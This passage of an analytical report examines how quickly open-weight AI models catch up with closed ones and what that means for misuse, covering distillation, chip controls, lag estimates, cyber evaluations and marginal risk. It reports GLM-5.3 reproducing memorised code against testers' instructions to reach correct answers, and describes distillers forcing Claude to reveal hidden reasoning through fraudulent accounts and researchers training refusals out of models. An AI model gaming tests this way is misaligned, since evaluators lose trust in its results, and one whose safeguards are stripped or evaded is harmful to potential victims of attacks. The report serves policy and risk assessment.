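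Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes that people can use only what they train themselves, that developers keep their spending constant, and that everyone shares in better methods. They then relax all three assumptions. In practice, the largest developers have raised their spending fastest. They also hire many of the best researchers and have stopped publishing much of what they find. Both changes widen the leaders' advantage, while published weights narrow it by letting people use a capable model without paying to train one. For misuse, the access effect therefore mainly determines how many organisations could publish a dangerous model, and only one of them has to do so for others to be able to use it.

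The leaders' advantage also shrinks where extra performance stops being useful. Pilz and colleagues give the example of reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. A better model adds almost nothing, so everyone else catches up. Some criminal uses are probably like this. Once a model can write a scam message that reads like a native speaker's, a more capable model may not make the message much more convincing.

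### What distillation saves

A model learning a difficult task by reinforcement learning may fail many times before it succeeds, and every attempt uses computing time. A developer who has a stronger model's solutions can train on those directly, which is called distillation. The solutions are more useful if they include the stronger model's reasoning, because the student model can then imitate the method as well as the answer. Developers of closed models therefore hide or summarise this reasoning, and companies that want to distil those models try to recover it. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic found that operators linked to Alibaba had added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning first. The operators used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts and collected over 151 million exchanges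 between May and July 2026.

The answers cost little compared with training. Anthropic attributed 23 million exchanges over the same months to Moonshot. If the answers averaged 1,000 tokens each, all 23 billion tokens would cost about $1.2 million, even at the $50 per million that Anthropic charges for Fable's output. Longer answers would cost more, and the text sent with each request would add to the total.

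But 23 billion tokens is only about a thousandth of the 20 trillion in Huang's example. Distillation on this scale can improve a pretrained model but cannot replace pretraining. Toner told the Senate that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some phases of the work, but not steal a model wholesale. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), expects measures against distillation to slow Chinese developers' updates between flagship models. He thinks the flagships themselves depend more on computing power.

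A distilled model also learns only from the answers the original model gives. K3 did well on general tests but poorly on the hardest hacking tasks in the joint British and American evaluation. The leading American models gained full control in 20 of 41 tasks based on flaws in Chrome, and K3 in none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain this. Anthropic's classifiers block advanced hacking requests, so a training set built from Claude's answers would contain few good examples, but the evaluators had switched those classifiers off for the tests. The explanation is plausible, though a model trained with less computing power would probably also fail the hardest tasks first. More direct evidence that filters hinder distillation comes from Infobae, which reports that Z.ai first tried to extract Fable's hacking skills, found its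 defences too difficult to get past and turned to Claude Opus 4.6.

The evidence is less clear on whether blocking distillation slows a rival for long. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from November 2026, cites people familiar with Z.ai and Moonshot. One said that better safeguards had helped to delay Z.ai's next flagship. Another said that Moonshot had found Anthropic's and OpenAI's models harder to use and had begun distilling Google's and Meta's instead. A developer can therefore protect its own models' answers while rivals still gain the capability by distilling another developer's models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) calls distillation helpful to Chinese companies but "not a panacea", and predicts that changes to distillation will not decide how far open models trail closed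 ones.

The practice is also ordinary and often legitimate. Google distils its large Gemini models into the faster Flash versions. Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for Inkling. Closing an account could not have stopped this, because Kimi K2.5's weights were public.

### Did Moonshot copy Fable?

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026. Rumours spread within days that it had distilled the model. On 21 July Huang denied them and credited original changes to the architecture. The next day Kratsios wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable for K3. The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reports that he also accused the company of acquiring servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and using them in Thailand, probably for training.

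Several AI researchers objected that he had not published the information. Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so the company would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days, which Xian called "Guinness World Record stuff" (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). China's Commerce Ministry also denied the charge, though the research centre CSET, which translated the ministry's statement, notes that it also argued that distillation is widespread in both countries (CSET, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*).

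Xian's reply is a good answer to the idea that Moonshot built K3 out of Fable, since nobody pretrains a model with 2.8 trillion weights in two weeks. It is a weaker answer to what Kratsios wrote, because a developer could add Fable's answers late in post-training. Fable had also been available for a time in June, before a government order took it offline. Distillers can also move quickly. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how another Chinese developer, MiniMax, redirected its campaign within 24 hours of a new Claude release.

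Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that on 8 September the FBI and two other American security agencies named Moonshot among six Chinese companies that they said had systematically mined American models since 2024. Two days later Anthropic published its own findings, which included the 23 million exchanges. It said Moonshot had also secretly forwarded about 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, and shown customers Claude's answers as if they were Kimi's. Anthropic added that Moonshot had found a way to extract Claude's hidden reasoning.

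Most of those forwarded requests went to Claude Opus, not Fable. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) says that only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, and Z.ai made the attempt on Fable that Infobae describes. Anthropic and the government may know more than is public, but the public evidence supports the accusation that Moonshot distilled Claude, which is different from the one Kratsios made.

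K3's behaviour also fits that accusation. Users reported that it introduced itself as Claude, and a test by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt of how the model identifies itself also supported the accusation. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* found that asking K3 to act as Claude did not change its style, and suggests that training had merged any Claude material into K3's normal manner. This evidence cannot identify which Claude model the material came from, or rule out that K3 learned some of it from the many Claude conversations people post online.

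Even if Moonshot did use Fable's answers, they would explain only part of K3's capability. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and criticised the release, conceded that distillation could not account for K3's performance. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator thezvi thinks that Moonshot clearly distilled Claude, probably including Fable, but that K3 may be no better than expected for a model its size. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to control who has a capability, because Moonshot would probably still have released a strong open-weight model in July, or soon after, if Anthropic had blocked every one of those accounts.

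### Having the weights and running them

Anyone with enough disk space can download K3, but few people own a computer that can run it. OpenAI compressed the 117 billion weights of gpt-oss-120b into about 65 gigabytes. At the same size per weight, K3 would take up almost 1.6 terabytes. Downloading it would take under four hours on a one-gigabit connection, but running it would fill the memory of 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each, and the text the model is working on would need more. K3 uses only 16 experts at a time, which reduces the computation, but all the experts must stay in memory because the next token may need different ones.

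At $5 per chip-hour, those 20 chips cost $100 an hour to rent. That is expensive for a hobbyist but affordable for a gang that expects to extort millions from a company. The cost limits the scale of an attack more than it prevents one. Running a model for thousands of simultaneous users or agents takes many more chips. Even Moonshot stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions within 48 hours of launching K3 because demand was close to the limit of its machines.

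Renting access from a company that already runs the model avoids all of this. Fortune lists K3 at $15 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable, $4.40 for GLM-5.2 and $0.87 for DeepSeek V4. A few hundred answers cost a few dollars at most. However, the provider can filter and record requests, which is a drawback for criminals.

People can do without a provider later, when someone releases an equally good model that is small enough to run on their own computers. Alibaba's largest Qwen 3.8 model has 2.4 trillion weights, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. By early November, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) was running a Qwen 3.8 model with 27 billion weights, about a ninetieth as many, on a laptop. The smaller model is less capable, but such models improve quickly, partly because developers train them on much more text than they used to. Epoch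 AI found that training data per active weight in open-weight models has grown about threefold a year since 2022. The developer pays for the extra training once, and everyone who runs the model afterwards needs less hardware.

A dangerous capability therefore becomes available in stages. Companies and well-funded criminals can use it soon after somebody publishes the model's weights, and people with ordinary computers can do so perhaps a year after it first appeared at the frontier. Thieves could get the weights before either group, though they would still need the chips to run them. Toner estimates that a leading model's weights fill several terabytes, which makes them difficult but not impossible to smuggle out. Size alone is not much protection, since hackers took four terabytes in April 2026 from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to American AI developers.

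### Can chips keep the frontier in few hands?

Chips are the only physical item on this list, so a government can count them, license them and stop them at a border. Weights are files, and a training method may be short enough for an employee to remember. The case for relying on chips is that pretraining a flagship model takes thousands of them, and only a few companies can make or buy that many.

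An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of large numbers of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot rents most of its computing power and prefers foreign suppliers. The Business Times cites a person familiar with the company who said it expected the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to foreign computing power, because capacity in China could not make up the shortfall. A source close to Z.ai said the rule could push its next flagship, with about 3 trillion weights, into 2027. These are anonymous predictions from companies with reasons to complain about the rule, but they are consistent with the training arithmetic.

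The opposing case is that efficiency makes up for a shortage of chips. While its flagship was delayed, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights, and said a new design let the model match others three or four times its size. Interconnects calls it surprising that closed developers, with so much more computing power, did not pull further ahead of open ones in late 2025 and early 2026. It also argues that training a model near the frontier costs little compared with serving it to millions of people, so if one country banned large open models, others could still afford to train them.

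That record does not show how Chinese developers would do under tighter controls, because they still had access to American chips. They rented them abroad and, if Kratsios is right about the servers in Thailand, also got round the controls.

The formula for falling costs gives a rough idea. If a limit cuts a developer's computing power by a factor *k*, and efficiency improves by a factor *r* each year, the developer needs

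*d* = ln *k* / ln *r*

years to get back to where it would have been. With *r* = 3, halving the computing power costs about seven and a half months, and cutting it to a tenth costs just over two years. The real delay could be longer, since researchers also use chips to discover better methods, or shorter, if they can distil or borrow what others have found. Meanwhile the leaders keep their chips and benefit from the same improvements. A tight limit could therefore preserve their advantage for as long as it held, even though every particular capability eventually got past it.

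US restrictions on chip exports might not hold back Chinese developers for long. Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei to train models on Chinese processors. Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows the industry, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether such systems can sustain long training runs at a competitive level. If they can, the United States will lose much of its ability to slow China's flagship models by restricting chips.

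Chip limits affect misuse mainly through the few companies that train and publish large models. Delaying K3's successor by six months would give hospitals and software companies that much longer before criminals could download it. The delay would not limit misuse of K3 itself. The November rule applies to arrangements above roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and a criminal can run K3 on about 20.

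## How far behind the leading models the downloadable ones are

The capability lag is the time between when an ability first appears in a closed model and when it appears in an open-weight one. Estimates for 2026 range from about two to ten months. Most of that variation comes from what people measure and how, so a government that plans around a single figure could be badly wrong about how long it has before a new ability reaches open-weight models.

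### Computing a lag

The simplest method compares two dates. Take an open-weight model's score on some test, find the first closed model that scored at least as high, and count the days between the two releases. If *s* is the open model's score, *t* the day its weights became public and *F*(*u*) the best closed score up to day *u*, then

lag = *t* − (the earliest *u* for which *F*(*u*) ≥ *s*).

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long downloadable models take to match the leading models' scores on an index that combines many tests. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. The model scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before that release.

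The lag is smallest on release day, then grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. By 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. Its predecessor, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind when its weights came out in late July. If no other open model had beaten K3 in the hundred days before K3.1 Pro arrived, the lag would have climbed to about 195 days and then dropped to 64. In general, if a new open leader appears every *n* days and each is *L* days behind at release, the average lag is *L* + *n*/2. With K3's 95-day lag and a hundred days between leaders, the average would be about 145 days.

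Epoch AI instead averages the lag over time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model then available and found the latest date on which the leading model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted the open model as level if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. The average lag was four months. It would have been six months if Epoch had required the open model's main score to be strictly higher. The looser rule suits a cautious defender because it gives the date by which an open model may have caught up, while the stricter rule gives something closer to the date by which it probably has.

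All these methods measure how old the abilities of today's open models are. Policymakers usually want to know how long open models will take to match today's best closed ones, and past gaps can be a poor guide to that because only the gaps that have closed have a known length. Suppose closed models passed ten milestones last winter, and open models matched four of them after four months but have still not matched the other six after nine. The completed gaps average four months, but the other six have already lasted more than twice as long.

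### The estimates

The table gives the main estimates, several of which concern hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a version of Epoch's index restricted to cybersecurity. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, compared models by the length of the hacking tasks they could finish, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The figure for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, comes from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, and was reported in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

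| Date | Who measured | Subject | Lag | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | 3 months | Average since January 2023 on a combined index |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule | Daily average on the same index, January to May |
| May 2026 | CAISI | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months | Combined score across several subjects |
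| Spring 2026 | Independent comparison of 17 benchmarks | General ability | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones | Time between the first closed and first open model to pass each score |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months in general, 4 on cyber | Closest earlier closed model |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General ability | 93 days; 177 for the best American open model | First closed model with the same score |
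| During 2025 | AISI | Cyber | 6–10 months | Internal tests of models released January to September |
| Spring 2026 | Lyptus Research | Cyber | 5.7 months | Length of task completed |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4–7 months | Short tasks and simulated networks |
| September 2026 | NIST | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | About 4 months | Comparison with leading US systems |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Combined index of cyber tests |

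The last two rows give different estimates for the same model, GLM-5.3, and the figures from its developer, Z.ai, were more favourable than either. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well a model finds known security flaws. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), that was higher than the scores of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so GLM-5.3 had no lag on this test.

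### Why they disagree

The largest difference in the table is between public and private tests. When a test's questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and a developer can keep adjusting a model until it does well on them. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much this may matter. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real programming problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on one of CAISI's own private tests.

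Irregular, a security research firm, noticed similar behaviour in GLM-5.3, which repeatedly reproduced code from memory after testers had told it not to and so reached correct answers without working them out.

Flattering scores account for only part of the difference. PortBench is also harder, and a hard test separates models better than an easy one. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through an outside hosting company, whose copy may perform slightly worse than the original. OpenAI also had access to one of the private mathematics tests. Both the hosting problem and OpenAI's access would make open models look further behind than they are. The hosting problem does not affect CAISI's comparison, because CAISI hosted the model itself and first checked that it could reproduce two of Z.ai's published scores.

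Easy tests cause the opposite error. On one set of school olympiad problems GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97.1%, which says little except that both have outgrown the test. CAISI therefore combines tests with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. On its scale, the odds that a model with ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *b* are

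odds = 10^((*θ* − *b*)/400).

A model with an even chance of solving a task would solve it ten times out of eleven after improving by 400 points. The estimated gap still depends on which tasks are included. That probably explains much of why CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind in the same month that Epoch put the best open models four months behind. Epoch says its index may understate the gap because it relies on public results.

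The lag is also longer on long tasks than on short ones. On AISI's 70 short problems, each testing a particular skill such as reverse engineering, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. AISI also tested the models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Attacking it involves 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long job, though the attack stalls in either case.

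### Time, tokens and money

A lag also depends on how much each model is allowed to spend. Lyptus found that with a budget of two million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex could complete, half the time, tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. With ten million tokens the figure was 10.5 hours. Lyptus also found that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Going from 3.1 hours to 10.5 is about 1.8 doublings, so five times as many tokens bought as much as

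1.8 × 5.7 ≈ 10 months

of progress. If open models respond to a bigger budget in the same way, an attacker could overcome a six-month lag just by spending more. Users of closed models can spend more too, so this does not close the gap between the two groups. But it does mean that an ability first seen in a closed model on an ordinary budget may be available to a patient criminal earlier than the table suggests.

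The extra spending need not be large. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and calculated that DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost $0.28 per task at its developer's advertised price. Tests that give every model the same number of tokens therefore understate what an open model can do for the same money.

### Models that nobody outside has seen

Raschka measures the lag from the date a closed model becomes publicly available. By then the developer has usually had the model for some time, and may have a better one it has not released. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026, so counting only public releases would date that model too late or omit it.

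If closed developers hold their best models back for longer, the public frontier moves more slowly and open models can appear to catch up even when they have gained no ground on the best closed models. Axios reported in August that some American companies were holding models back for longer because of security risks. A government looking only at public scores might conclude that withholding models had stopped working just as developers began doing more of it.

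### One model, several lags

Joint tests of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, show how much the estimated gap can depend on the measure used. The two bodies published the results on 23 July 2026, a few days before Moonshot was due to release the model's weights.

K3 finished the network "The Last Ones" in one of ten runs. Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, had first finished it in April. If one success is enough to count as catching up, K3 was three to four months behind.

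K3's one success in ten attempts is weak evidence that it has caught up. A model that really succeeds a tenth of the time would fail all ten attempts about a third of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35), and the conclusion would then have been that K3 had not caught up. The two most reliable closed models succeeded six and seven times out of ten. Reliability matters more to some attackers than to others. Someone with a long list of poorly defended targets can accept nine failures for every success, but someone who needs to get into one particular hospital cannot, especially since a failed attempt may set off alarms. The test does not capture that risk, because the simulated network has no alarms or defenders.

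The average number of steps gives a less precise estimate of the gap. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the strongest American models step 28.5. GLM-5.2 had got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, so closed models must have passed step 17 between Opus 4.5's release in November 2025 and April 2026. That puts K3 three to eight months behind. TechInformed points out that the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so reaching step 17 of 32 does not mean completing about half the work.

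The second test, ExploitBench, consists of the 41 Chrome tasks and gives credit for each stage of an attack. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. On the most severe outcome, full control of the target, K3 scored zero, compared with an average of 20 for the strongest models. The lag on this outcome can't yet be calculated, because closed models had reached it by April and downloadable models still had not in July.

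| Measure | Kimi K3's result | When closed models got there | K3's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| General index | Level with an earlier closed model | 95 days before | About 3 months |
| Finishing the network once | 1 of 10 attempts | April 2026 | 3–4 months |
| Average progress through the network | Step 17 of 32 | Between November 2025 and April 2026 | 3–8 months |
| Finishing the network most of the time | Not achieved | By July 2026 | Unknown |
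| Taking full control in a browser attack | 0 of 41 tasks | By April 2026 | More than 3 months, still growing |

The barrier that this zero seemed to show in July lasted about a month. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August and held back the weights for two weeks for safety work. When Anthropic tested the model on ExploitBench, it built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). On a harder internal test, it took control in 4% of tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had succeeded in none.

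*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of these tests, describes Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated attacks of this kind on its own. If so, the ability went from one closed model to a public download in four to five months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in alarm about open weights, but NIST's estimate of four months is similar, and a company trying to make its own model look special would be unlikely to report a near tie.

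Even then, GLM-5.3 had matched only part of what closed models could do. In Irregular's tests, it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment with somewhat different scenarios. An open model that is four months behind at breaking into a browser can be considerably further behind at carrying out a multi-stage attack.

### Is the lag shrinking?

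The gap in hacking ability between the leading models and the downloadable ones shrank between 2025 and the middle of 2026. AISI's estimates are the best evidence because the same team measured both periods. Those estimates fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. Barry's later figure of 6–7 months comes from a different set of tests, so it does not show that the gap is growing again.

The lag in general ability shows no clear trend. Epoch's average rose from three months to four. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released its R1 model, and has grown since. Raschka's release-day figures rise and fall: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro.

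Trend lines have predicted this gap poorly. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* extended the trend on a popular index and projected that open models would catch up with the leading ones on 3 December 2026. Dborin also checked 18 separate benchmarks, on which the lag was steady at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Comparisons over several years are even harder, because the tests that separated models in 2023 are now too easy. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, therefore uses different tests for each period and scores models against the best of their time.

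The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. Lyptus found that the length of hacking task a model can handle doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period since 2019, but every 5.7 months since 2024. A model six months ahead can handle tasks about one and a half times as long at the slower rate, and about twice as long at the faster one. Defenders therefore face a bigger jump in ability when downloadable models catch up after the same six months.

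### What could widen it

Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that tighter rules on rented chips and better defences against distillation could increase the lag of Chinese models, many of them open, from three to six months to about nine. This is plausible because less frequent releases alone would increase the average lag. Suppose losing access to foreign computing power lengthened the interval between Moonshot's major releases from six months to a year, but each new model still arrived two months behind, as K3.1 Pro did. The average lag, which is the lag at release plus half the interval, would rise from 2 + 3 = 5 months to 2 + 6 = 8. The increase could be smaller if another open developer released a strong model in between.

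Closed developers may also improve their models in ways that open developers cannot easily copy. Interconnects points to reinforcement learning on user feedback, which favours companies whose own services have millions of users.

Current scores do not establish how far behind the downloadable models are. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 points on one widely used index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. But the index's publisher had recently changed its tests in a way that hurt Chinese models, and the size of a gap in points does not indicate how long it will take to close. On the index Raschka used, which keeps a common scale over time, the same two models scored 368 and 337.

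### Measuring the time a closed release buys

A government deciding whether to press for a closed release needs to estimate how long downloadable models will take to match the leading ones at tasks that could cause the particular harm it fears. A general index is the wrong place to start because it mixes hacking with mathematics and science questions. AISI's simulated networks are a better guide, though they would need active defenders and alarms to resemble a well-run company's network.

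The testers would fix the task and the required success rate in advance and keep the details private. They would measure the lag from the date a developer first found the ability in its own laboratory, which the developer would have to disclose, to the date an open model passed the test. They would test each new open model as a criminal would use it, with its refusals removed and a budget set in dollars instead of tokens. They would also publish the cases in which no open model had yet passed, as medical researchers do with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, because leaving them out would make the lag look shorter.

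How long defenders have to prepare also depends on when they learn of the ability. If a developer keeps a new ability secret for the first two months and an open model matches it after five, hospitals have only three months' warning. The shortest lag seen for a similar ability is a more useful guide than the typical lag, because a defence timed to the typical lag will be late about half the time.

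Evidence from 2026 suggests that keeping Mythos Preview closed gained roughly three to four months before an open model could occasionally break through a small, poorly defended network, and four to five months before one could build browser attacks about as often as Mythos Preview could. No comparable series of measurements exists for biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other abilities.

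## Whether a release adds to harm, and whether defenders can keep up

Delaying the release of a model's weights by a few months protects people only if the release would have added to the harm and defenders use the time well. But attackers may already have a model that is nearly as good, and some defences take far longer than that to build.

### Counting the harm a release adds

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds, given the models and information people already have. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in 2024 that open models should be judged by this risk rather than by everything harmful they can do, since people could do much of that anyway.

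Suppose 100 people a year attempt some kind of attack. Without AI, 1% would succeed. With the best model already available, 2.5% would, and with a new open-weight model, 3% would. The release therefore adds 0.5 expected successes a year. Comparing the new model with no AI at all would give an increase of 2, four times the release's actual effect.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) divides the expected harm from terrorism into the number of attempts (*N*), the share that succeed (*p*) and the severity of a success (*S*):

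expected harm = *N* × *p* × *S*

The invented case changes only *p*. If the release also encouraged 20 more people to try, there would be 120 × 3% = 3.6 successes, and the release would have added 1.1 successes. If instead attempts stayed at 100 and defenders used the new model to find their own weaknesses, bringing the success rate down to 2.4%, the release would have prevented 0.1 successes. A test of how much a model helps an attacker does not measure the extra attempts or the improved defences.

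The comparison also depends on what other developers are about to do. If a rival would have published an equally good model two months later, the release adds half a success a year for only two months, or about 0.08 successes in total. Any one developer can reasonably make this argument, but if they all make it, each can point to the next developer's release and no release seems to matter.

Small additions can also build up. Suppose this release is the first of ten, and each raises the success rate by a fifth, as the step from 2.5% to 3% does. After the tenth, the rate is

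2.5% × 1.2¹⁰ ≈ 15.5%,

or 13 more successes a year than before the series began. A regulator who compared each model only with the one before it, and allowed increases of up to a fifth, would have approved all ten. To avoid this, the regulator could keep comparing new models with those available on a fixed date, or set a limit on the total risk.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous others could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They then played the attacker, using OpenAI's reinforcement learning tools.

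They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero and left its general ability intact. They then trained it further in biology and hacking. For biology, they taught it to use a web browser better and gave it specialist questions, including some about laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted mistakes. For hacking, they used 264 puzzles from security competitions.

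They compared the results with three open-weight models of the time (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below the "High" level in its safety framework. A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and did worse on the other three. In separate tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's model with browsing. It outscored human experts on written questions about biological threats, which it had previously refused to answer, but was still worse than them at finding mistakes in protocols. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the ordinary gpt-oss. OpenAI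 concluded that the release might add a little biological risk.

The hacking version barely improved on the original, which had never refused the hacking tasks and so had no refusals to remove. It failed every simulated network unless the testers gave it hints, largely because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and gave up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker might manage that on a private copy of some software, but so many failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

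The comparison was somewhat unfair to gpt-oss, because OpenAI did not give the rival models the same extra training. With that training, they might have performed better, and the marginal risk might have been smaller. On the other hand, the training sets were small and the tools basic, so a better-equipped attacker might have got stronger results from gpt-oss. OpenAI also wanted to release the model and ran most of the tests itself.

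### The same reasoning in 2026

OpenAI's method is still good, but its conclusion depended on gpt-oss being fairly weak in absolute terms and no stronger than what people could already download. Open-weight models are no longer weak at hacking. GLM-5.3 built complete browser attacks nearly as often as Claude Mythos Preview. Kumari reports that Anthropic also gave the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash public information about two known flaws, one of them in Chrome. The model combined them into a working attack in eight hours, which cost $20.40 and required 20 minutes of a person's attention. Anthropic's researchers could weaken GLM-5.3's refusals while keeping most of its ordinary abilities.

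General weaknesses limited gpt-oss's hacking ability, and training it on hacking did little to fix them. Developers have since made models much better at long tasks of every kind, which also makes them better at carrying out attacks.

Comparing a new model with what is already available can also understate its danger once a dangerous model is public. GLM-5.3 had a large marginal risk because no earlier open-weight model could do as much. An equally capable model released a month later would have a small marginal risk, although it would be just as dangerous. Wallace and colleagues foresaw this problem and asked developers to consider absolute risk as well, in case a series of releases brought open models to a dangerous level without any obvious jump. They thought even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

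A new frontier model may add little to ordinary crime because older models are already good enough for it. Lawfare describes a hacker who gave Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 vague instructions and let them do much of the technical work. It concludes that Qwen 3.6, run locally, could now do that work. A stronger model makes more difference to people attacking well-defended targets.

### What models add to a web search

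In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of technology, published the first results of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, which tests how much help models will give. The results covered nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. Every prompt asked for help with some terrorist activity, and stated a harmful purpose, a research purpose or no particular purpose.

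Models complied more often with requests that claimed to be for research (42%) than with those that stated a harmful purpose (17%). Overall, 57% of responses were full refusals, and another 15% began with a warning and then supplied the material. The models refused about 80% of requests concerning explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and running autonomous operations. Developers seem to have trained the models mainly on the questions they expected.

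Tech Against Terrorism tested the common objection that people could find the same information with a search engine. It had software run the equivalent web searches, gathered what a competent person could find in a similar time, and graded how much more the model provided. About a third of responses gave real help beyond an ordinary search. On chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public information, and nine produced accurate material that someone could act on.

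Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, were the safest, with the Chinese model MiniMax close behind. An open-weight developer can evidently train a model to refuse as reliably as a good closed one. But two other models in the sample, which third parties had published with the safety training removed, complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

The testers covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse they had identified. They asked each question once, without follow-ups or jailbreaks, so a persistent user could probably get more help. But the graders scored only the written answers, and nobody tried to use them to carry out a task, so the results do not show how many novices would succeed.

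They also don't measure marginal risk. In the invented case, comparing a model with a search engine gives the difference between 1% and 3%, but a release decision depends on the difference between 2.5% and 3%. The benchmark is good evidence that AI models as a group can help terrorists, but weak evidence that one more open-weight model would make things worse, especially when people can already download one that complies with every request.

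Tech Against Terrorism has also recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help, involving at least 11 tools and more than 70 deaths. Nobody knows how many of these attacks would have happened without AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, the think tank CSIS expects AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses.

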